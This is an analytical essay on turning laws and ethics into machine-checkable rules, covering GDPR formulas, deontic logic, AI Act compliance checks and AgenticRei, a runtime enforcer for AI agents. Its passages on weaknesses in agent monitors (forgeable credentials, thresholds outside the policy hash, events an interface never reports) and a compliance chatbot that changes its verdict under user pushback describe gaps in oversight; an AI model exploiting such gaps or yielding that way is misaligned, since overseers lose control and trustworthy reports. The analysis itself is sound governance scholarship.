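The lender can word its own rules to suit a machine, but a law is harder to translate. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić set four requirements for a formal version of a law. An enforcer for it must exist. The real system must be able to report, block and trigger events as the formulas assume. The formulas must capture an acceptable reading of the law, and both lawyers and programmers must be able to understand them. A tool can check the first requirement automatically, but people must check the other three.

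They applied their method to DAPRECO, a collection of more than 900 formulas with which Robaldo, Bartolini and other researchers had tried to cover most of the GDPR. Legal experts had validated a small part of it, and Article 7(1) had served as the example. That article is itself an accountability duty. A company that relies on consent to process someone's personal data must be able to demonstrate that she consented. Without its bookkeeping, the DAPRECO formula had this shape:

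```
ALWAYS ( ( processes_data AND relies_on_consent AND gives_consent )
         IMPLIES able_to_demonstrate_consent )
```

The mistake is in "gives_consent", which has no temporal operator. The formula therefore imposes the duty only if a customer consents at the same moment the company processes her data. If she ticked a box in January and the company used her data in March, the company would not have to demonstrate anything. Hublet and colleagues corrected this by writing "ONCE gives_consent".

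They also changed the vocabulary. DAPRECO based processing on a purpose, which consent then authorised, whereas the law bases processing directly on consent. DAPRECO's record of consent also left out who had received the consent. After these repairs, they assumed that the enforcer could observe all the relevant events and block data processing. WhyEnf then confirmed that the formula was enforceable. The enforcer must block processing if and only if the system can't demonstrate earlier consent.

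Hublet and colleagues suggest that the legal experts missed the mistake because nobody had written down what the event names meant, and because DAPRECO's notation for time was too complicated even for experts to use properly. They found many similar faults in the provisions of seven articles. Their own study involved no lawyers, so some of their corrections may be wrong too. The timing error seems beyond dispute, though, and it is worrying that the reviewers did not notice that one missing word had removed the duty from nearly every real case. An expert's approval of a formula is therefore rather weak evidence that it matches the law. Testing the formula on a few ordinary cases, such as the customer who consents in January, would probably have revealed more.

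The corrected formula has another limitation. The enforcer learns whether the company is "able to demonstrate" consent from the company's own system, which reports yes or no. A regulator would ask to see the proof and might find it inadequate. In Bovens's terms, the questioning and judging that belong to a forum have become a value that the actor reports about itself. (Vague legal terms such as "fair" raise further difficulties of translation.)

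With help from a legal expert, Kalinowski (2025) listed 16 GDPR requirements that software can enforce and used the list to test three web application frameworks. The list is short for a regulation of 99 articles, but many of those articles concern regulators and courts and were never meant for software.

### Discrimination and the limits of a single run

Suppose the lender adds a rule against sex discrimination, under which the system must not refuse a woman if it would have accepted her as a man. Each application is one run. The trace shows that a woman asked for 20,000 euros and the system refused her, but not whether her sex made a difference. To find out, we would have to compare her run with one that never took place, in which the applicant was a man and everything else was the same.

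A monitor that judges each run by itself can't apply such a rule. Schneider's example was the leaking of secrets. Whether a program's public output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Discrimination has the same structure, with the applicant's sex in place of the secret. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018; a different Schneider) explains that a monitor that only observes a program's run may miss leaks, because it has no information about the branches the program didn't take.

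One partial workaround is for the lender to run its model again with the applicant's recorded sex changed and compare the results. This test is useful, but it doesn't change her occupation, her spending or anything else from which the model might infer her sex.

The lender could also treat a whole year of lending as one long trace and compare the refusal rates of men and women. WhyEnf's published language can't count or add, but EnfGuard, a newer tool described in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), supports functions and aggregations such as counts and sums. A difference in rates is still weaker evidence than the missing comparison, since the two groups may differ in income or debts. It is also unclear how an enforcer should respond to a difference. If it blocked the next refusal of a woman to even out the rates, it would be treating applicants differently because of their sex. A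 monitor for discrimination should probably raise an alarm and leave the response to people.

### Rules that clash

So far each rule has stood alone. When several people write rules for one system, two sensible rules can make impossible demands together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. (They shorten the five adjectives to SLEEC.) If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless she doesn't agree to this, in which case it must not call for four minutes. (The paper's explanation makes it three.)

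Suppose the user falls and declines help, and the smoke alarm sounds straight afterwards. One rule now requires the robot to call within two minutes, while another forbids it from calling for four minutes. A program called a model checker, which searches through the possible sequences of events, can find such clashes before anyone builds the robot. The paper suggests cutting the ban to one minute, so the robot can wait for it to end and still call in time.

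That removes the contradiction, but it weakens the user's refusal in every fall, including the great majority with no fire. Giving the smoke rule priority would weaken her refusal less, and the smoke alarm is the stronger trigger in the paper's description of the robot in operation. People still have to decide which rule should take priority when the checker finds a conflict.

A second tool, which examines all the rules together, found a more serious problem: the robot would never call for help for someone lying unconscious on the floor, because an unconscious person can't agree to the call. The fix limited the ban on calling without agreement to responsive users, so the robot needed a new ability to detect whether the user was responsive.

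### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties, such as those in a contract's penalty clauses, apply only because somebody has broken another duty. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the simplest deontic logic can't represent them. A version of his puzzle arises for the lender. While a person reviews a doubtful refusal, the lender should hold back the notice of refusal, because the reviewer may reverse the decision. If nobody escalates the case, the lender should at least send the applicant her notice. Let e stand for "the lender escalates the case" and n for "the lender sends the notice".

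1. The lender ought to escalate the case: O e.
2. It ought to be that, if the lender escalates the case, it doesn't send the notice: O(e → not-n).
3. If the lender doesn't escalate the case, it ought to send the notice: not-e → O n.
4. The lender doesn't escalate the case: not-e.

All four could easily be true of a careless lender. But standard deontic logic also holds that if O(p → q) and O p are both true, so is O q, and that O p and O not-p are never both true. The contradiction then follows in three steps.

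5. From 1 and 2, by the principle about "if": O not-n.
6. From 3 and 4, by ordinary logic: O n.
7. The lender ought to send the notice and ought not to send it, which the other principle rules out.

In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program reasoning from these sentences could derive any duty at all.

Rewording doesn't help much, because it turns a rule meant to guide the lender into a trivial consequence of something else. If we write the rule about holding back the notice as e → O not-n, it is true of any lender that fails to escalate, whatever its policy on notices, because the "if" part is false. If we write the rule about sending the notice as O(not-e → n), it follows from the duty to escalate alone. So does O(not-e → not-n), which gives the opposite instruction.

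One repair is conditional obligation. O(q | p) means that q ought to be the case given p. We rank the possible outcomes, and the formula is true if q holds in the best of those where p holds. The best outcome overall is that the lender escalates the case and holds back the notice. The next best is that it fails to escalate but sends the notice, and the other two are worse. All the lender's duties are now true together, because O(not-n | e) and O(n | not-e) apply to different circumstances. However, we can no longer automatically infer "send the notice" from "given no escalation, send the notice". Somebody has to specify when the lack of escalation counts as settled. The lender can still escalate the case at nine in the morning, for example, but not once the refusal has taken effect.

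Another repair uses defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception applies, as with the "unless" clauses in the robot's rules. The lender would hold back the notice unless nobody had escalated the case. Programmers find such rules easy to write, but treating a breach as an exception is risky. If the failure to escalate also cancels the duty to escalate, the lender appears to have done nothing wrong. A third approach ranks the rules by priority, so that the duty to send the notice overrides the duty to hold it back. This works well for clashes that somebody has foreseen.

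Temporal logic can also hide the original breach. Suppose the lender writes "escalate within 24 hours or send a notice within 48". A trace with a notice but no escalation then complies fully, and a regulator who checked it against the formula would find no failure to ask about. Two formulas are better, one that records the failure to escalate and another that requires the notice. Sánchez and colleagues conclude that representing contracts fully may need a richer logic, but that formulas about traces seem to be enough for monitoring. That looks right, as long as whoever writes the formulas keeps the original duty separate from its remedy.

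### AgenticRei

Software companies now need such rules for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software. Telling the model the rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them, so *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, June 2026) puts them in a separate program. The prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts each action an agent attempts and identifies who is attempting what on which resource. It then checks the rules and permits or blocks the action. It also blocks the action if no rule applies or the program hits an error.

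Several widely used policy tools can only allow or deny actions, but AgenticRei can also attach an obligation to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company's computer but must then notify the head of information security. A waiver, which the paper calls a dispensation, can release the agent from an obligation. In a banking example, an agent that makes a large payment must report it to the American authorities within 15 days, unless the other party belongs to a class that the law exempts. Priorities settle conflicts between named rules. For instance, a permission for agents with a credential from the company's compliance authority overrides a general ban on exporting regulated data.

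Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent passing messages to and from the rule engine. But the prototype only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with a list and doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so anyone who could forge the name would get through. Joshi and colleagues had not yet connected the prototype to the software on which companies run their agents, and it couldn't check a set of rules for conflicts in advance.

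AgenticRei also does not guarantee that agents meet their obligations. It always registers the duty and tells the agent about it, but the agent still has to carry it out, and the program raises an alert if the deadline passes. This seems unnecessarily cautious for notifications, since an enforcer like WhyEnf could send the message itself just before the deadline. For duties that need human judgement, an alert may be the most that software can do.

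The banking example is relevant to R1 because it forbids an agent to make a high-value payment without approval from the treasury. Joshi and colleagues want to prevent companies from gradually relaxing such limits until nobody remembers deciding to. In their design, the limit is part of the policy, and every logged decision includes a hash, a short code computed from the policy files that identifies the version in force. If a lender quietly changed 5% to 10%, later entries in its log would carry a different hash.

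The published example doesn't quite achieve this, however. Its rules mention "high-value" transactions but don't include the threshold. The component that intercepts the payment attaches that label before the payment reaches the rule engine. Unless the company stores the threshold with the policy files, someone could raise it from 50,000 to 500,000 and the hash would stay the same. The company could also alter old log entries without leaving a trace.

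### What the enforcer takes on trust

Even a flawless enforcer depends on the events that the system reports to it. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the 2022 breach of Optus, a telecommunications company, in which an attacker stole the personal data of about a third of Australia's population. Optus had access controls, but because of a coding error an old interface to the database did not use them. An enforcer with a perfect formalisation of the rule "only authenticated users may read records" would still have let the attacker in, because the interface would not have reported those requests to it.

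The same paper gives a checklist for auditing event reports. Its central idea is that the system must never fail to report an event that can only count against it, and must never falsely report one that can only show it complied. For R1, every refusal that takes effect is an event of the first kind. The lender would have to find every route by which a refusal can reach an applicant, including the letter, the app, the call centre and perhaps an offer that silently expires. "A person decides" is an event of the second kind. If the system reports it whenever a clerk clicks "approve all" on a list of 200 cases, the formula is true even though the review is worthless.

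R3 is a special case because a monitor can't check from the log alone whether every step is in it. Finding a missing entry requires another source, such as the bank's payment records or a complaint from an applicant.

The risk score raises a different problem because it can be wrong even when the system reports it accurately. If the system estimated a 4% chance of error when it refused the applicant, but the real chance was 12%, the enforcer still worked correctly and the log shows full compliance. An auditor could look for such errors by comparing past estimates with what later happened. This is particularly hard for refused applicants, because no one can observe whether they would have repaid a loan they never received.

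## How legal and ethical terms change when they are turned into code

Somebody at the lender chose which events count as refusals and which people count as qualified before the enforcer for R1 received any reports. A different choice would have produced a different rule, even if every report were accurate. Legal philosophers have argued about such choices since the 1950s, using examples much simpler than a loan. More recently, researchers have asked programmers and lawyers to turn real laws into code and compared the results.

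### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. An official who knows the language can apply the rule to the core cases, but has to make a choice about those in the penumbra, perhaps by weighing quiet in the park against children's enjoyment.

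Hart called this feature of language open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove it. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are unsettled for the cases they didn't foresee. Legislators who banned vehicles without thinking about electric toy cars never decided how much they objected to toy cars. A longer definition helps only with the cases somebody thought of. A ban on "any powered vehicle over 50 kilograms" lets in the toy car, but it also keeps out many electric wheelchairs.

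A program that applied this definition would refuse entry to both the wheelchair and a lorry, and would log both as ordinary refusals. The penumbra therefore remains after the rule is programmed, but a programmer now has to make the official's choice earlier, without seeing the case, and may not notice that there is a choice.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he argued that officials rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look clear. Suppose local patriots want to put a military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck still runs, so it falls within the core of "vehicle", but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to exclude it. Fuller also imagined a rule that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed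 train at three in the morning, has nodded off sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Most people would rather fine the second man, even though only the first slept.

Hart later accepted part of this, writing in 1983 that a rule's obvious purpose can help to settle what its words mean. Frederick Schauer gave a better answer to Fuller in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), arguing that the truck is a vehicle and that the rule, as written, forbids it. Whether an official should apply a rule when the result is silly is a separate question, and the answer depends on how far we trust officials to make exceptions. This seems right. Applying words literally sometimes gives bad results, and lawmakers who set an age of majority accept that.

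A legal system can decide how strictly a human official must follow a rule's wording when the result is bad, but a program always applies the words literally unless somebody has written an exception. Suppose a customer of the lender presses "submit" twice by mistake, and the system refuses the second copy with an estimated 8% chance of error. R1 requires a qualified person to review that refusal, although nobody has lost anything. This wastes only a few minutes of the reviewer's time. Failing to require a review that is needed is more serious. If the system offers an applicant a loan at 40% interest and predicts that she will turn it down, R1 requires no review because the system hasn't refused her.

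### Whether ethics can be codified

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes deeper in ethics. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can reduce what a good person knows to a set of rules. He wrote that however carefully someone drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

To defend this, McDowell attacked the assumption that anyone who acts consistently must be following a rule that could be written down. He borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil gets as far as 1000 correctly, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Giving him another formula may not help, since he could misunderstand that too. The rest of us agree on 1002 because we share similar training and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell thought that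 if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, kindness shouldn't have to rest on a code to count as rational.

This is a good argument against demanding a code, but it doesn't show that codes must fail. The doubt applies equally to adding 2, which computers do without trouble, so it can't explain why ethics would be harder to program than arithmetic. McDowell's claim about mechanical rules depends mostly on the observation that counterexamples keep appearing.

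Jonathan Dancy offered an explanation of why they appear. He is a particularist, and argues most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. If I find out that you stole it from a library, it may no longer be a reason. Similarly, missed payments usually count against a loan applicant, but not if the bank's own error caused them. If she missed them while in hospital and repaid everything within a month of coming out, they may even count slightly in her favour.

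Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that rules can handle all this. A rule can state that missed payments count against an applicant unless the bank caused them, and logicians designed defeasible rules for such exceptions. Dancy would need to show that the list of exceptions never ends, which a few examples can't do.

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, probably gives the best reply to particularism. People learn words like "fair" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and often agree with each other. They could hardly do this unless fair actions shared a pattern that a finite mind can learn.

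I think this reply rebuts the claim that ethics has no patterns, but it helps people who want formal rules less. A pattern that people can learn may still be far too complicated to write down. A machine-learning system might learn it from examples, as children do, and behave well. But without a written statement of the pattern, nobody could use a mechanical procedure to decide from recorded facts whether the system had followed it.

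A lender's rules can also be good enough without capturing the whole of ethics, as long as they produce better results than the realistic alternative, which may be a tired clerk who goes by instinct. If McDowell and Dancy are right, we can still have a code, but we should expect it to go wrong sometimes and give people a way to correct it.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested whether a numerical rule avoids most of these problems. They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, which compare two numbers and, in many places, apply regardless of a driver's intentions.

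*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes the experiment's design. A sensor recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted the speeding violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. The researchers asked some to implement "the letter of the law" and gave others a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

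All the programs used the same speeds and limits, but they issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a 2015 article by the same researchers, reported that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. That route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none.

This disagreement came from how the programmers applied the limit, not from the words "speed" and "limit". They had to decide how many offences a driver commits by staying above the limit for ten minutes. If each reading is an offence, a sensor that takes readings twice as often doubles the count. They also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses. This matters in practice because hills pushed the car above the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly at it, as Practical Ethics notes.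 According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers attributed the variation partly to a choice between enforcing every violation and following the law's intent by tolerating minor ones.

These questions had seldom come up in traffic enforcement, because a police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, ignores small excesses and writes one ticket. Enforcement depended on these habits, but they weren't written into the law. When the programmers replaced the officer with code, they had to write their own rules for what she had done by habit, and their rules differed.

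The experiment used one drive and programmers with no legal training, and the extreme results don't show how many programs came close to them. A legislature could fix most of the problem in two sentences, by defining a continuous stretch of speeding as one offence and setting a tolerance. The study therefore shows that a rule with an exact number in it can still be far from complete, but not that a speed limit is impossible to encode. Robohub reports that all but one of the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and that the exception said she would if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

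R1 has the same gap. If the lender refuses a couple's joint application, then refuses it again that afternoon after they correct one figure, it could count one refusal or two, or four if it counts each person separately. The choice makes little difference while the lender is only checking its own work, but it would matter a great deal if a regulator fined the lender for each breach.

### Three lawyers and one copyright act

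Lawyers might have agreed more than the West Point students did. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The three had already worked together on a similar project and shared its conventions for naming files and terms. They wrote the code in Turnip, a language that combines defeasible rules with deontic logic.

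The coders first had to define atoms, which in Turnip are statements that are either true or false, such as "the work is a computer program", and then combine them into if-then rules. In the first week each coder worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions to copyright, which permit fair dealing with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on a list of key atoms. Then they separately encoded three other provisions, on what copyright is and how people infringe it.

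For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of items the two had in common by the average of their two totals. The table gives this ratio averaged over the three pairs, before and after the researchers tidied up differences in spelling, tense and structure.

| | Week 1, separate terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Shared rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
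| Shared atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Shared rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Agreeing on vocabulary seems to have made the coders' terms much more consistent, but it helped much less with their rules. Even after the meeting and the tidying, two coders had well under half of their rules in common. The two weeks are also hard to compare, because the coders worked on different provisions in each, and those in the second week may have been easier to encode. Three people are too few for general conclusions.

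The percentages probably also exaggerate the legal disagreement, because the researchers' program compared text rather than meaning. "If A or B, then C" means the same as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but the program would have found nothing in common between them. Coders also differed in how finely they divided the law. For the exception about research or study, one coder wrote a single atom for the purpose and another wrote eight.

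But some differences in style can change the outcome. One provision gives the owner of a literary work an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals, unless the work is a computer program. The first coder wrote one rule, roughly "if it is a literary work and not a computer program, the right exists". The second wrote a general rule that the right exists and a higher-priority exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues call both versions technically sound. But in the logic they describe, a rule applies only when somebody has established all its conditions. If nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, the first coder's rule does not apply, because "not a computer program" is unproved, while the second coder's general rule does apply, because nobody has proved the exception. The two versions therefore place the burden of proof on different people, even if neither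 coder intended that.

The lender's rules involve the same choice. "Refuse unless the applicant has shown a stable income" and "accept unless the lender has shown an unstable one" treat people with incomplete records in opposite ways.

Mistakes of this kind can be expensive. Witt and colleagues cite Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to recover welfare payments. Because of legal errors in its code, the government claimed hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and the resulting class action led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. They therefore recommend that, after the technical check, people with legal training compare the code with the meaning that courts would give the statute. They accept that some doubts will remain, because whether a use of a work is fair depends on facts that nobody has before the case arises.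 Their coders put an asterisk on atoms that needed human interpretation.

### Where encoding works

Some laws are much easier to encode because they mostly describe a calculation. *Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, presents a programming language of the same name for such laws. Statutes often state a general rule first and the exceptions several pages later, and Catala lets programmers write code with the same structure. The code sits next to the passage of law it implements, so a lawyer can compare them line by line.

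Its designers tested it on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their main home keep up to 250,000 dollars of the gain untaxed. They also encoded the complicated French system of family benefits. This produced strong evidence for encoding, because their more careful translation revealed a mistake in the program officials were already using to apply the law.

The designers also showed the code to French lawyers and asked them five questions, before and after a question-and-answer session of about 15 minutes. The lawyers gave many more positive answers the second time, but many still would not certify that the code did "exactly what the law says and nothing more". *Catala* attributes this to their unfamiliarity with American tax law. That is plausible, but their reluctance may also have been sensible, because legal experts had validated the GDPR formula even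 though it was missing the word "once".

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues translated much of a 1981 British law on citizenship into logical rules. One rule makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. To apply it, the program may have to work out whether the parent is a citizen, and so on back through the family. A computer can follow such chains more reliably than people can. The Act was new, so the programmers had almost no court decisions to take into account.

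But the Act also requires some applicants for citizenship to be of "good character". The program couldn't judge character, so its user had to supply the answer. Section 121 has a similar term. A program can calculate the tax on a house sale once somebody has established that the house was the seller's main home, but if she divided her time between two houses, an official has to look at the circumstances.

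Encoding works well for the connections between legal concepts, and for concepts that the law defines by dates, sums of money or entries in a register. A person has to decide whether the remaining terms apply, which is reasonable as long as she knows she is being asked for a judgement. In R1, for example, a manager could certify that each reviewer is "qualified". Problems begin when the designers want the program to make these judgements too.

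### Forty-three checks for the AI Act

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) translate Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act into 43 checks that a system either passes or fails. These articles set the duties for high-risk AI systems, though the EU has since postponed those duties. Some checks run before a company releases a new version, and others run while people are using the system. Each check leaves a record that names the article concerned.

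Several of the checks are straightforward and useful. One applies to chatbots that look up documents before answering. The Act requires a provider to get a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but that phrase is open to interpretation, and replacing the documents may not count. The check compares a hash of the current documents with a hash from the last assessment, and requires the company to test the system again if they differ. One company rebuilt its chatbot's document collection weekly without reassessment, and after three rebuilds the share of answers with invented content had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. Even a corrected comma would trigger a new test, but an unnecessary automatic test takes few resources.

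Article 15 is harder, because it requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paul and Nandy don't pretend that the Act contains a number. They ask the company to declare one and record its reasons, using this formula:

```
threshold = max( floor, baseline − tolerance )
```

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from that level the company will accept. The floor is a minimum based on the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. Suppose a provider claims its system resists 96% of attacks, the tolerance is 4 points and the floor is 85%. The threshold is 92%, so a system that resists 90% of attacks in testing fails.

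If the provider had claimed only 88%, subtracting the tolerance would give 84%, so the floor of 85% would apply and the same system would pass. A provider can therefore make the test easier to pass by claiming less. Holding providers to their claims is worthwhile, but under this formula a level can count as "appropriate" partly because the provider promised so little. A second check requires the threshold to be at least as high as the floor, but any threshold computed with the formula already meets that requirement.

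Most of the protection therefore has to come from the floor. Paul and Nandy suggest basing the floor on a benchmark until official technical standards exist. A benchmark can show how well other systems perform, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough for people applying for credit. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the result also depends on which attacks the company includes in its test.

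### Eight measures of bias

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". A chatbot that gives advice has no single output, like accept or refuse, that one could compare between men and women. The bias may lie in how it frames its advice. Paul and Nandy replace bias in framing with eight measurable proxies:

- how positive the recommendation is
- whether it stresses caution or opportunity
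- how much it hedges
- how many direct instructions it gives
- the school grade needed to read it
- how many claims it makes per 100 tokens (words or parts of words)
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses
- how many explicit figures it offers

The test sends the chatbot the same request many times, changing only one detail about the person asking, such as age, income, region or apparent gender. It then checks each of the eight measures for statistically significant differences, correcting for the fact that eight tests produce more false alarms than one. The chatbot passes only if no difference is significant. In a test with 500 queries, the advisory chatbot failed on three measures, most clearly on caution and the strength of its recommendations.

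The company had run no test, so this one is an improvement. But it changes the meaning of the requirement in several ways. The Act refers to biases in data, while the test examines answers. The test also counts every significant difference as bias, although a good adviser should probably be more cautious with someone who has a low income and no savings. And a chatbot could pass while giving women worse advice than men, as long as the tone and the number of figures were the same. Paul and Nandy admit that their proxies will miss biases they don't measure.

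A company can also improve its chances of passing by testing less. Small samples seldom produce statistically significant differences, so a biased chatbot that fails with 500 queries might well pass with 20. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify the smallest difference that matters and require enough queries to detect it. Somebody would have to decide how much difference in tone is acceptable.

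### The number left inside a precise rule

Another check concerns human oversight. When a system acts too fast for people to approve each answer, Paul and Nandy let them review a sample instead, provided it is large enough to detect a 5% deviation in quality at 95% confidence. The advisory chatbot answered 12,000 queries a day, and its company reviewed 50 of the answers, or 0.4%, which the check flagged as far too few.

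The rule sounds exact, but "detect a 5% deviation" has at least two reasonable meanings. It could mean that, if 5% of answers are faulty, the reviewers should be 95% sure to see at least one faulty answer. The chance that a random answer is fine is then 0.95, so the chance that n answers are all fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. We need

```
1 − 0.95^n ≥ 0.95
```

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59, so the company's 50 reviews were nine too few. With 50 answers, the chance of seeing a fault is about 92%.

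The rule could also mean that the reviewers should be able to estimate the share of faulty answers to within 5 percentage points. The usual formula, which assumes the least favourable case of 50% faulty answers, gives

```
n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385
```

Fifty reviews are far too few for that. If the company could safely assume that about 5% of answers were faulty, it would need only about 73 reviews.

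| What "detect a 5% deviation" means | Answers to review |
|---|---|
| See at least one fault if 5% of answers are faulty | 59 |
| Estimate the share of faults to within 5 points, if it is near 5% | about 73 |
| Estimate the share of faults to within 5 points, whatever it is | about 385 |

Paul and Nandy describe the company's sample as far short, which suggests that they had something like the last meaning in mind. Even then, the rule has to specify whether the company must reach the figure every day or can build up to it over several days. At 50 reviews a day, it would pass 59 on the second day and 385 on the eighth. At five minutes each, 385 reviews a day would take 32 hours of staff time, compared with about five hours for 59. All these figures assume that a reviewer recognises a faulty answer when she sees one.

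### How well the checks matched an audit

Paul and Nandy compared their checks with audits in which lawyers and engineers reviewed the same systems by hand. The checks found all eight problems that the auditors had confirmed in the advisory chatbot, and all four in a system that wrote marketing text. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged.

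The saving is impressive if it holds up elsewhere, but two systems are a very small sample. The match is also less surprising than it sounds, because most of the eight problems were things the company had not done or not recorded, and software is good at finding missing records. For example, the company had run no bias tests or simulated attacks, and had kept no record of who produced some of its training data. A more informative test would show whether the checks could distinguish a careful bias review from a careless one with the same paperwork.

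Paul and Nandy classify the marketing system as limited-risk, so Articles 8 to 15 do not bind it. Yet three of its four problems concern Articles 10, 11 and 15. These may be real weaknesses, but they are not breaches of the Act. The checks depend on somebody having already classified the system correctly, because classification requires legal judgement.

### Tools that classify and then stop

Many companies will use tools much simpler than a set of 43 checks. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 online tools meant to show people how the Act applies to their systems, and examined 12 of them closely. Most were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical documents or test results. The most prominent had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

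Ten of the 12 covered Articles 5 and 6, which determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set out the duties for high-risk systems. None of the six questionnaires that adapted to the user's answers covered any of these duties. A lender could learn from such a tool that its system is high-risk without finding out whether its human reviews are adequate.

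One would expect this pattern from open texture. Questions about classification fit a decision tree fairly well, but questions about adequate oversight require evidence and judgement. However, several of the tools are presented only as classifiers, and the study measured whether a tool addressed an article at all, not whether every answer was legally correct.

One tool misclassified lawful AI systems because it left out part of a legal definition. The EU AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, applies to its use by law enforcement in public places. The tool asked only whether the system performed "real-time biometric identification" and classified it as prohibited if the user said yes. A company with a lawful system had to give a false answer to continue. Another tool avoided the problem by including the missing conditions in its question.

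Tao and colleagues saw no tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a conclusion. One chatbot called a system prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a user who wanted a lenient classification could object in the same way. The researchers also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "if". Some of that caution is appropriate, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact would settle the question.

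### Who can contest a declared number

Paul and Nandy answer much of this criticism well. Every method of checking "appropriate" robustness requires choosing a number, even a manual audit, where the number may exist only in the auditor's head. Their system records each number with its source, so an assessor sees "a defensible derivation they can contest". They are right that this is an improvement. If the speed-limit programmers had declared their tolerances and their definition of one offence, a lawyer could have found most of the disagreement in an afternoon.

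But someone has to be able to contest the number. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets providers of most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess creditworthiness, do their own conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessor who reads the derivation may therefore be a colleague of the engineer who wrote it. A public authority can later demand the documents and act on what it finds. If it does examine them, it is the most plausible forum in Bovens's sense.

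The refused applicant is in a much weaker position. The Act allows her to complain to the authority and, in many cases, to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision about her. Neither right lets her see the company's records of its thresholds. She probably doesn't know that a 5% threshold exists, let alone that 3% would have sent her case to a person. A higher threshold benefits the company and harms applicants like her, but most of the people who can see the number work for the company.

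Declaring a number may even make the lender harder to challenge. Under a standard such as "appropriate", a judge can consider what happened to the applicant and ask whether the safeguards were good enough. If the number replaces the standard, the judge asks only whether the lender met a number it chose itself. Courts and regulators can avoid this by keeping the legal standard in force and treating the declared threshold as evidence of what the lender thought appropriate. They can then still find that the threshold was wrong.

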